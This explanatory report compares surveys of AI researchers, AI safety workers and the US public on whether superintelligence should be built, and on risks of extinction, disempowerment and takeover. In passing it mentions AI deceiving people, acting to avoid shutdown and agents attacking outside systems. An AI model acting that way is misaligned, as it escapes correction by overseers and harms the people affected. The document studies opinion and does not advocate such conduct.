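About 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had been less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts had tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the subject. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace 2017) explains that the invitations to the 2016 survey mentioned only "progress in the field", so people discovered the questions about extinction after they had started.

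Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they could compare responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners can't have made up most of the sample. But people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of disaster, so over-representing them would raise the average. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she had. Their absence would probably matter less, since senior and junior respondents gave similar estimates.

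Many researchers would be worried even if nonresponse bias were large. If the 85 percent who didn't respond were only half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 22 percent (0.15 × 38 + 0.85 × 19) instead of 38 percent.

The UCL survey was larger, but a smaller share of those invited answered. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 replies they analysed came from 4.3 percent of the people they had emailed. They offered no payment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, Grace uses the lower figure and complains that the UCL team did not seem to have measured how non-response affected its results. The UCL team's later paper accepts that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly,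 but does not estimate how much this affected the results.

### What nobody asked

These surveys come closest to measuring whether the superintelligence likely to be built on the present path would be good. AI Impacts asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, and the median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that machines vastly better than humans at every profession would follow within 30 years, so many probably had something like superintelligence in mind. But the question did not specify who would build it or when. Respondents could therefore have been judging different things, such as a careful international project in 2090 or a company racing its rivals in 2030.

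Researchers have not answered whether anyone should build superintelligence now, only related questions, mostly about speed. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's association, in which 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts saw a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, but this forecast does not show whether they would favor doing so.

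*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35 percent who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which did not offer stopping as an answer. The new figure also combines people who would accept a modest delay with people who want a halt.

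AI Impacts, the UCL team and the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask whether a superintelligence would be good if it were safe and people kept acceptable control over it. Two researchers could give the same chance of extinction and prefer the same speed of AI development even if one longs for a superintelligence and the other would hate to live alongside it.

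## What people who work on AI safety say

People who work on AI safety put the probability of disaster much higher than AI researchers in general do. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed the people attending. They asked for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and the median answer was 25 percent. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers similar questions in 2023, the median answers were 5 to 10 percent.

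Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The middle half fell between 14 and 50 percent. Nine people said 70 percent or more, which raised the mean to 34 percent.

The respondents agreed more closely about dates. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of existing by 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences over dates account for only about 6 percent of the variation in the risk estimates.

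### What counts as a bad outcome

Respondents' answers vary partly because they interpret "disempowerment" differently. One took it to mean a future in which humanity has lost control and almost none of its values survive. This excludes a future in which people "deliberately empower a successor species that retains many of our values", even if AIs make the decisions. Another would not count a future still shaped by what humans wanted on reflection, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Both futures resemble ones that Moravec and Faggella describe. A third respondent put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

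Others saw no such comfortable middle ground. One expected that handing over control, by whatever method of alignment, would probably end in extinction too.

The headline figure can depend heavily on which reading respondents use. Suppose someone gives 8 percent to extinction, 12 percent to machines taking over and discarding human values, 20 percent to a deliberate handover to successors who keep those values, and 60 percent to humans staying in charge. This person should answer 20 percent on the narrow reading and 40 percent on the broad one, which also counts the deliberate handover. If all 59 respondents held these views, the median would be 20 percent if most read the question narrowly and 40 percent if most read it broadly.

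The 25 percent is therefore hard to use as an estimate of either loss of human control or a bad future. It probably understates how likely respondents think loss of control is, because some of them left out handovers they would welcome. It may overstate how likely they think a bad future is, because others counted kinds of disempowerment they don't consider bad. The question also covered every cause, not only AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Still, differences in how respondents read the question can't explain the whole range of answers, since someone who answered 5 percent thinks the risk of extinction alone is at most 5 percent, while someone who answered 95 percent sees almost no chance of humans staying in charge.

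Small online polls suggest the same confusion. When a user of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, asked what "doom" meant, about four-fifths of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

Some people in the field also think that survival could be worse than extinction. They work on "s-risks", the risks of suffering on an enormous scale among humans, animals or digital minds. *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports on polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. A panel of 14 researchers leaned towards thinking that extra work on s-risks matters more than extra work on existential risk, while voters on the EA Forum leaned against it. But about half the panel specialised in animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, so its answer is weak evidence of what alignment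 researchers in general think.

### Fear of people as well as machines

The summit's organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into each of several areas. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), answers for this area averaged +0.78. The average was +0.51 for work on "better futures", which aims for a good long-term future and not only survival, and −0.14 for work on takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern.

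The question was about where to put additional effort, and misalignment already gets a lot, so the negative average doesn't show that attendees had stopped worrying about misaligned AI. That average came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032; those who expected it sooner leaned towards doing more. Some respondents may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that they had to mark something down to mark anything up, while others may have felt free to ask for more of everything.

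In their memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the risks from aligned AI, including a takeover by humans, could be as important as alignment itself. Someone who believes this may share Nielsen's doubts about building even an obedient superintelligence.

Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that should get significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The ranking doesn't show what respondents want advocates to ask for, because someone who wants outside audits of AI companies and someone who wants a worldwide ban would both choose advocacy. One respondent said the organisers should have listed a slowdown, pause or moratorium as a separate category among the dangers and fields, and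 would have given it "much more".

### One cluster of opinion

A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent members of the same circle, then polled them and presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think. Several widely read memos had argued for prioritising AI-enabled human takeover, the option that came top in the poll. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

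Another commenter listed five groups with distinct outlooks that he did not think the summit's usual circle covered. They included PauseAI, Anthropic, academic machine learning and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. A summit attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

The organiser who replied accepted that a meeting about existential risk will attract people who already worry about it, and that some had read the memos before taking the survey. But he thought the effect was smaller than the critic suggested. He said the organisers had soon begun to sort the memos by attendees' votes, and those on the risks of aligned AI had done well on their own merits. Many people had probably taken the survey before reading much, he added, though he did not have full data on this.

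The memos could explain some of the enthusiasm for work on human takeover, and comparing early answers with late ones would show how much. They are less likely to have affected the estimates of risk. The choice of guests affects every answer, though the direction is hard to determine. Inviting more people from MIRI would probably have raised the 25 percent estimate, and inviting more academics would probably have lowered it.

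### What the field thought of itself in 2023

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) was an earlier set of interviews, for which the interviewer deliberately sought a range of opinion. Between March 2023 and February 2024, 17 safety experts were asked to imagine that their community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what it had done. Eight talked about technical solutions, most often thorough tests of the most advanced models. Seven mentioned regulation, usually a requirement to pass such tests before release, and six mentioned spreading a safety mindset among developers. Four thought that anything that improved society's understanding of AI would help, and three favoured slowing AI down.

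They also criticised their own field. The most common complaint, from nine, was that it had relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular, and two of these thought it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, who want many of the same tests and audits. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although worries about safety had helped inspire all three. Daniel Filan, one of the researchers interviewed, said that if people alarmed by climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

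Some of the criticisms contradicted one another. Four people thought some of the field's public voices were too extreme or strange, while David Krueger, an academic, thought the field was too shy about saying plainly that AI might take over. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, while Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thought the field had put too much faith in back-room deals and too little in the public. Alex Turner would have preferred AI to develop more slowly but saw proposals for a pause as a panicked response to scenarios he found baseless.

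Nora Belrose, another researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 percent and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5 percent. She therefore wanted more open-source AI, so that elites could not keep the technology to themselves. Another interviewee saw the misuse of open-source models as a threat to humanity's existence. People who fear concentrated power and people who fear misuse can want opposite policies, even if neither group is much worried about misaligned machines.

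*Big Picture AI Safety* warns readers not to treat these numbers as poll results. Not every subject came up in every conversation, so if nine people made a complaint, that does not mean the other eight disagreed. The interviewer chose people partly for seniority and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it. All 17 interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

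Three of the interviewees complained that the field had neglected governments and the public, and in 2026 the summit's attendees ranked advocacy and governance well above technical research. This is only weak evidence that opinion in the field has changed, because different people were answering different questions.

### Whether they want it built

No survey appears to have directly asked people who work on AI safety whether they want superintelligence. CaML collected 1,444 votes across 15 polls about alignment on the EA Forum in summer 2026, but that question is not among those in its report. The available evidence is mostly about pausing.

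*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) has the largest sample, about 125 alignment researchers. The survey reached nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, and most doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed. But most also rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might make AI more capable.

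Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what other alignment researchers thought, and they often guessed wrong. Most did not expect AGI within five years but believed that their colleagues did. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes a similar error in an older survey of people working on long-term risk from AI. Its author had predicted that more than 80 percent of researchers at five leading organisations would see over a 10 percent chance that unsolved safety problems would ruin much of the future's value, but on the closest question, 11 of 19 did. An insider's impression is therefore weak evidence of what the community wants.

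Two tiny polls from August 2025 addressed more directly whether advanced AI should be built. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, 39 users of the EA Forum placed themselves on a 21-point scale that ran from speeding up superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. About five chose never, ten wanted some form of pause immediately, and eight wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Twelve preferred other regulation, two were neutral, and two wanted to speed up a relatively safe American company. In a companion poll with 27 voters, at least two-thirds thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role. A critic who believes that the movement's money and influence favour racing to superintelligence pointed out that no large donor had voted.

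A single scale can't distinguish people who want a pause because they hope to build AGI safely later from people who hope nobody ever builds it. The most permissive voter in the early results chose neutrality, but only for the time being. This voter wanted developers to be liable for harm and AIs to have the right to own property, as Barnett proposes, once AI agents became much better.

About 30 people took part in the LessWrong version of *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, which let them agree or disagree with each option separately. They most strongly supported an immediate global pause, gave almost no support to a pause by one country alone, and strongly opposed never building AGI. These answers are consistent, since a pause now still allows AGI to be built later, but about 30 volunteers on one website cannot represent the profession.

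Some alignment researchers took a similar position when campaigners asked them to sign a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* lists the objections of people who agreed with the core of the statement but declined to sign. Some would not support a "permanent ban", or wanted the statement to explain how governments could lift the ban. Others did not want public attention, or thought the field should save its political influence for after a catastrophe. The campaigners replied that the statement never mentioned permanence, and that any ban can be reversed. They do not say how many people raised each objection. Some of those who objected to permanence may have done so because they thought no ban could last, not because they wanted superintelligence.

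## What the public says

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and most want proof that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it. It is much less clear how many want a permanent ban, because poll results range from 30 to 68 percent. These polls surveyed only Americans, although a superintelligence would affect everyone. The UCL team found the British public more pessimistic than AI researchers, but that question was about AI in general.

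### The pace of AI

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. NORC invites people to join such a panel at random, whereas people volunteer for the "opt-in" panels that many online pollsters use. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

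About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, the reason President Trump gives for not slowing down.

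Other pollsters got similar results earlier in the year. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent said "too quickly" and 2 percent said "too slowly". Blue Rose Research (2026) got 57 percent and 2 percent in March. About 15 percent of people in both polls were not sure. The answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99 percent, with almost nobody unsure, which may explain why its "too slow" figure is four times as high.

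People who think AI is moving too fast may not be thinking about superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, but someone worried only about their job might be satisfied with job protection and have no view on how capable AI should become.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They are also optimistic about what AI will do for science. In a March Ipsos poll, summarised in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66 percent agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 percent agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42 percent agreed with both.

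### Polls that name superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the most detailed poll on superintelligence with its 2025 statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. It defined "Superhuman AI" for them as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and told them that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents rated particular benefits and risks as reasons for or against building such systems.

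Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 64 percent of adults as "not bought in" to developing Superhuman AI under current conditions. This group combines people who would never develop it with people who would do so only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. The 5 percent who wanted it "as quickly as possible" appear in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Together the two reports give roughly this breakdown, in which the second, fourth and last figures come from subtraction:

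| When to develop Superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only once people confirm it is safe and controllable | 34% |
| An answer the pollster classed as "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| No answer in any of these groups | 4% |

Groups with a stake in the debate produced most of the other polls too. For *New Poll* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026 and asked about the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its question on superintelligence closely followed the wording of the institute's 2025 statement. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June for its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but according to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks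 From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023), it was also set up to advocate for responsible AI policies.

In September 2026, Data for Progress, a polling firm, put the Sanders–Casar bill to more than 1,300 likely voters, the week after the two politicians announced it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site that reported the result, does not name a sponsor. These are the proposals in the 2026 polls:

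| Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Superintelligence "prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe, and strong public support | 69% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, rather than no regulation | 63% | 17% |
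| AI Policy Institute, June | The same kind of ban, rather than mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Data for Progress, September | "Temporarily pause advanced AI development" and permanently prohibit superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

### Why the majorities differ

Almost everyone with doubts about AI will say that it is moving too fast. People who would never build superintelligence can also agree that nobody should build it until it is safe, so a question about waiting for safety groups them with people who would build it later. A poll can separate the two groups only by offering "never" as its own answer, and in Bryson Gillette's poll 30 percent chose it. Hardin's press release for the Future of Life Institute describes the whole 64 percent as wanting superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but omits that nearly half of them did not want it even then.

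Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but only 21 percent preferred it to mandatory standards. The institute also asked two questions about banning a local data centre, with the ban worded identically in both. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but 38 percent did when the alternative came with guardrails. The institute concludes that people who choose a ban on more powerful AI are mostly rejecting the absence of rules.

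That interpretation is reasonable, but the 21 percent doesn't measure support for banning only superintelligence, because the ban in the question covered every system more powerful than today's, including many that someone worried only about superintelligence might allow. The standards also included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control or helping to make biological weapons, so a voter could choose them in the belief that they would prevent a dangerous superintelligence. At least 48 percent of the voters must have preferred standards to a ban and also agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it.

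The Data for Progress question combined a permanent ban with a temporary pause, so voters who wanted the pause but doubted the ban had to accept both or reject both. The poll also offered no alternative proposal, so many voters may have compared the bill with doing nothing. The 68 percent who supported it therefore can't be compared directly with the 30 percent who chose "never" a year earlier. Some people may have changed their minds in between, particularly after AI agents attacked outside computer systems, but the two polls can't show how many.

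Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that in a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral status of AI and other minds, 71 percent supported government regulation that slows AI development. When the question asked about opposing such regulation instead, 37 percent said they opposed it. The two figures add up to 108 percent, which would be impossible if the wording made no difference.

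More neutral wording can lower support. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, polled 2,444 adults using more neutral wording to check an earlier YouGov result. It found 51 percent support for a pause, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions. The same year, the Sentience Institute found 69 percent support for a six-month pause. PauseAI US's claim that 70 percent of Americans want to pause AI is close to what some polls found, but at the top of the range.

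Definitions may matter as much. The Sentience Institute's survey did not define its terms, and the median respondent expected both human-level AI and superintelligence in five years, which suggests that many people made little distinction between them. In the same survey, 63 percent supported banning AGI that is "smarter than humans", which by most definitions would be superintelligence. Readers of news coverage can easily miss such details. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* describes another poll, in which people agreed that regulation should "actively prevent" superintelligence, but the article's full headline says they wanted to prevent it from "ever" being achieved.

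Even people who answer "never" may have no objection to a safe superintelligence and only doubt that anyone could make it safe. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67 percent called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop Superhuman AI, and 66 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to, so many respondents must have accepted both reasons.

In the same poll, 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop "Expert-level AI", which would match skilled human professionals. Only 58 percent called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to develop Superhuman AI, and 22 percent called it a bad one. Part of the gap may reflect fear of the more powerful system. Part may also come from people who want cures but don't want to live for centuries, and Bostrom's case for superintelligence would appeal to them less.

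Party differences also depend on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. The gap was nine points on the Sanders–Casar bill and one point on whether companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI. Some Republicans may treat a question about the current pace of development as a question about Trump's record, while a requirement for future AI has less to do with him.

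### The claim that 95 percent reject a race

Max Tegmark's slogan is that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, and he counts everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible" as an opponent. But about 11 percent wanted development to continue through normal business processes, which for AI companies currently means competing with one another. Another 16 percent gave answers that Bryson Gillette called ambiguous, and about 4 percent fell into none of its groups. Together, these people make up nearly a third of adults.

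Respondents were also more open to a race than the slogan suggests. When Bryson Gillette asked about particular benefits, 59 percent said competing with other countries was a good reason to develop Superhuman AI. Some of them may have preferred a careful competition, or thought the reason was good but not sufficient, but their answers don't clearly show opposition to a race.

The 5 percent figure also depends on respondents having to choose one answer. The poll separately asked whether people supported each of several approaches to developing advanced AI, including unrestricted development. Among the 15 percent of the sample who knew least about what AI can already do, 39 percent supported unrestricted development. Those supporters alone make up nearly 6 percent of all adults. Many of them probably supported other approaches too, since 73 percent of adults backed slow, heavily regulated development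 and 64 percent backed an immediate pause until developers prove safety. At least 37 percent of adults therefore backed both.

The poll supports a more modest claim than Tegmark's, that about two-thirds of adults did not want superintelligence developed under current conditions. A company could use his method to claim that 70 percent of Americans want superintelligence eventually, because 70 percent did not say "never". That would be wrong for the same reason, since the 70 percent includes people who were undecided or had set conditions that companies may never meet.

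### Who answers the polls

Polls disagree on whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. Blue Rose Research also found younger people more optimistic than older people. But the AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall.

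These polls asked different questions and recruited people differently. The AI Policy Institute and Blue Rose used online panels, while AP-NORC and Gallup recruit their panels at random. Young people who sign up to answer surveys online may like technology more than others their age. If so, polls that rely on volunteers would underestimate how many young people oppose superintelligence, and weighting by age would not correct the error.

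People who know more about AI are not consistently for it or against it. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can do and found that 72 percent of high scorers were "not bought in" to Superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so high scorers were partly people who had already heard reasons for alarm. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable than average. Campaigners and companies can each cite one of these results as evidence that the informed public agrees with them.

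Self-selection is an even bigger problem when anyone can take part. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), which the Future of Life Institute published to go with Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, asked readers whether they "want there to be superintelligent AI", and 14,866 people took part. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error below one percentage point, but people who visit an AI organisation's website and answer questions about a book on AI are unlikely to resemble the public. AP-NORC's 2,140 randomly recruited adults are much better evidence of public opinion.

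Tegmark's question nevertheless came closer than those in later polls to whether superintelligence is desirable in principle. He asked people what they wanted to exist, and then who should be in control if superintelligence arrived, while the recent polls are mostly about what companies or governments should do. A pollster could learn a lot by putting Tegmark's question to a random sample, with and without the assumption that engineers had made the system safe.

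### How opinion has changed

Americans have become more worried about the pace of AI since 2023. That year, 49 percent of the Sentience Institute's respondents said AI development was too fast, 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it was too slow and 19 percent were unsure. In February 2026, 63 percent of Pew's respondents said "too quickly" and 19 percent said "about the right pace". The two surveys used different samples and wording, so the 14-point rise is approximate. Using Blue Rose's March 2026 figure instead of Pew's, the rise would be eight points.

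Support for restrictions was already high in 2023, but there is less evidence that it has grown since. In an AI Policy Institute survey that year, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down, compared with 66 percent who told Ipsos in 2026 that AI needed to slow down. The Sentience Institute found 63 percent support for banning smarter-than-human AGI, five or six points below the 68 or 69 percent in the 2026 polls on superintelligence. Differences of this size could easily come from how the questions were worded.

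Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence of change. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved over the previous two years, so the public has not grown steadily more hostile.

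People's views on particular AI projects can also change independently of their views on AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose 12 points to 61 percent in a few months of 2026, while broader views of AI stayed stable. A politician who sees anger about a data centre therefore can't infer from it that voters have become more afraid of superintelligence.

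### Researchers and the public on conscious AI

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a representative sample of 825 American adults. Both groups answered the same questions about whether developers should build AI with subjective experience at all. Subjective experience here means having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain.

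Forty-one percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31 percent disagreed. Among researchers, 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed. Sixty-six percent of the public favoured regulating such systems immediately, while researchers were almost evenly divided.

Different forecasts don't seem to explain the gap, since both groups gave a median answer of 2050 for the year by which such an AI was as likely as not to exist. They differed more over the danger, with 59 percent of the public thinking that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, compared with 46 percent of researchers. Researchers may also value the work more, or trust themselves more to do it well, but the survey did not test either explanation.

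Some people who thought developers should refuse to build such systems did not want the law to stop them. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31 percent of the public agreed with a government ban and 41 percent disagreed. A year earlier, 70 percent of the Sentience Institute's respondents had supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI. Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer and an "I don't know" option, and asked about a ban by governments rather than a global one. These differences may explain much of the gap, so public opinion on a ban seems far less settled than either figure suggests.

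The results suggest that ordinary people are more willing than researchers to rule out conscious AI entirely, but they don't show that the two groups disagree in the same way about superintelligence. An AI could feel pain without being especially intelligent, and a superintelligence might feel nothing. Someone could therefore oppose conscious AI for fear that it would suffer, and still welcome a superintelligence that couldn't.

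Many members of the public may not clearly separate superintelligence from conscious AI. Most of the public surveyed thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no such majority among researchers. People who believe that very capable AI must be conscious might therefore oppose superintelligence for the same reasons they oppose conscious AI. To find out how many do, a survey would have to ask both groups directly about superintelligence, and separately about superintelligence without feelings.

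## Whether people disagree about facts or about values

Evidence could in time reduce disagreement about superintelligence if people disagree because they expect different things to happen, but it may not if they want different things. In that case, it might even divide people who now campaign together. Studies of experts mostly find that they have different expectations. But in nearly all of these studies, researchers asked how likely a catastrophe is, and any disagreement about a probability will look like a disagreement about predictions.

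### Three people and two policies

Let a world without superintelligence score 0, a good outcome +100 and a catastrophe −1,000. If *p* is the risk of catastrophe and *G* is the value of a good outcome, building superintelligence scores

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × 1,000.

Asha puts the risk at 5 percent, which gives an expected value of +45, so she wants to build. Ben shares her values but puts the risk at 25 percent, which gives −175. Clara agrees with Ben about the risk but values a good outcome from superintelligence at only +10, which gives −242.5.

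Now suppose that waiting would cut the risk from 25 percent to 5 percent, but the delay would subtract less than 45 points from each person's result. Ben wants a pause, because building afterwards would bring him +45, more than he would lose by waiting. Clara would get −40.5 from building even at 5 percent, so she wants a permanent ban. She and Ben are allies until the risk falls, and then Ben sides with Asha.

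Better evidence about the risk could settle Ben's argument with Asha but not the one with Clara. Ben would build at any risk below about 9 percent, Clara only below 1 percent. Only someone who gave the good outcome a negative score would refuse at zero risk. Dev values the good outcome at +100 but scores catastrophe at −10,000 because it would also prevent countless future lives, so Dev's limit is exactly the same as Clara's. The two would support the same policies at every level of risk, although Dev badly wants superintelligence and Clara hardly cares about it.

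The model leaves out a lot. It gives the world without superintelligence the same score for everyone, although Bostrom would count against it the deaths of people waiting for cures. It has no outcome between good and catastrophic, such as a comfortable life under machine rule, which people value very differently. It also assumes that if one developer refuses to build superintelligence, nobody else will build it, and that one person may weigh gains and losses on behalf of everyone. Some people reject this kind of multiplication because they think certain risks violate rights whatever the expected gain. People's judgments of risk and value may also not be independent, since those who dislike an outcome may persuade themselves that it is dangerous.

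### What experts argue about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. The revised version of the study, which was first posted in December 2025, covers 493 episodes. The models listed the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones, and sorted them into five types. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looked for premises that could not both be true. They counted a difference as a root of the disagreement if it did not follow from another difference between the same two speakers.

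These are the results for about 7,500 pairs that disagreed about existential risk, with the figures for definitions worked out by subtraction:

| Type of premise | Share of root differences | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.1% | 5.5% |

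Guests mostly accepted the same current facts but disagreed about what would happen next and why. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems would restrain bad ones. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

The method can detect disputes about values. About a third of the differences over AI companions concerned what is good or bad. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes such companions, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measurements, but he questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that they were meant to measure.

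Speakers often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues answer that their models also recover unstated premises, but the models can do so only when the argument wouldn't make sense without the premise. The choice of existential risk as the topic is a bigger limitation. Two guests who both expected a safe superintelligence, one delighted and the other appalled, would probably both count as optimists, so the analysis would never compare them.

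### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had worked in machine learning or published on it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers.

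The answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also want AGI sooner. (Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.) People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. But the UCL survey found that people can be keen on speed and also fear catastrophe.

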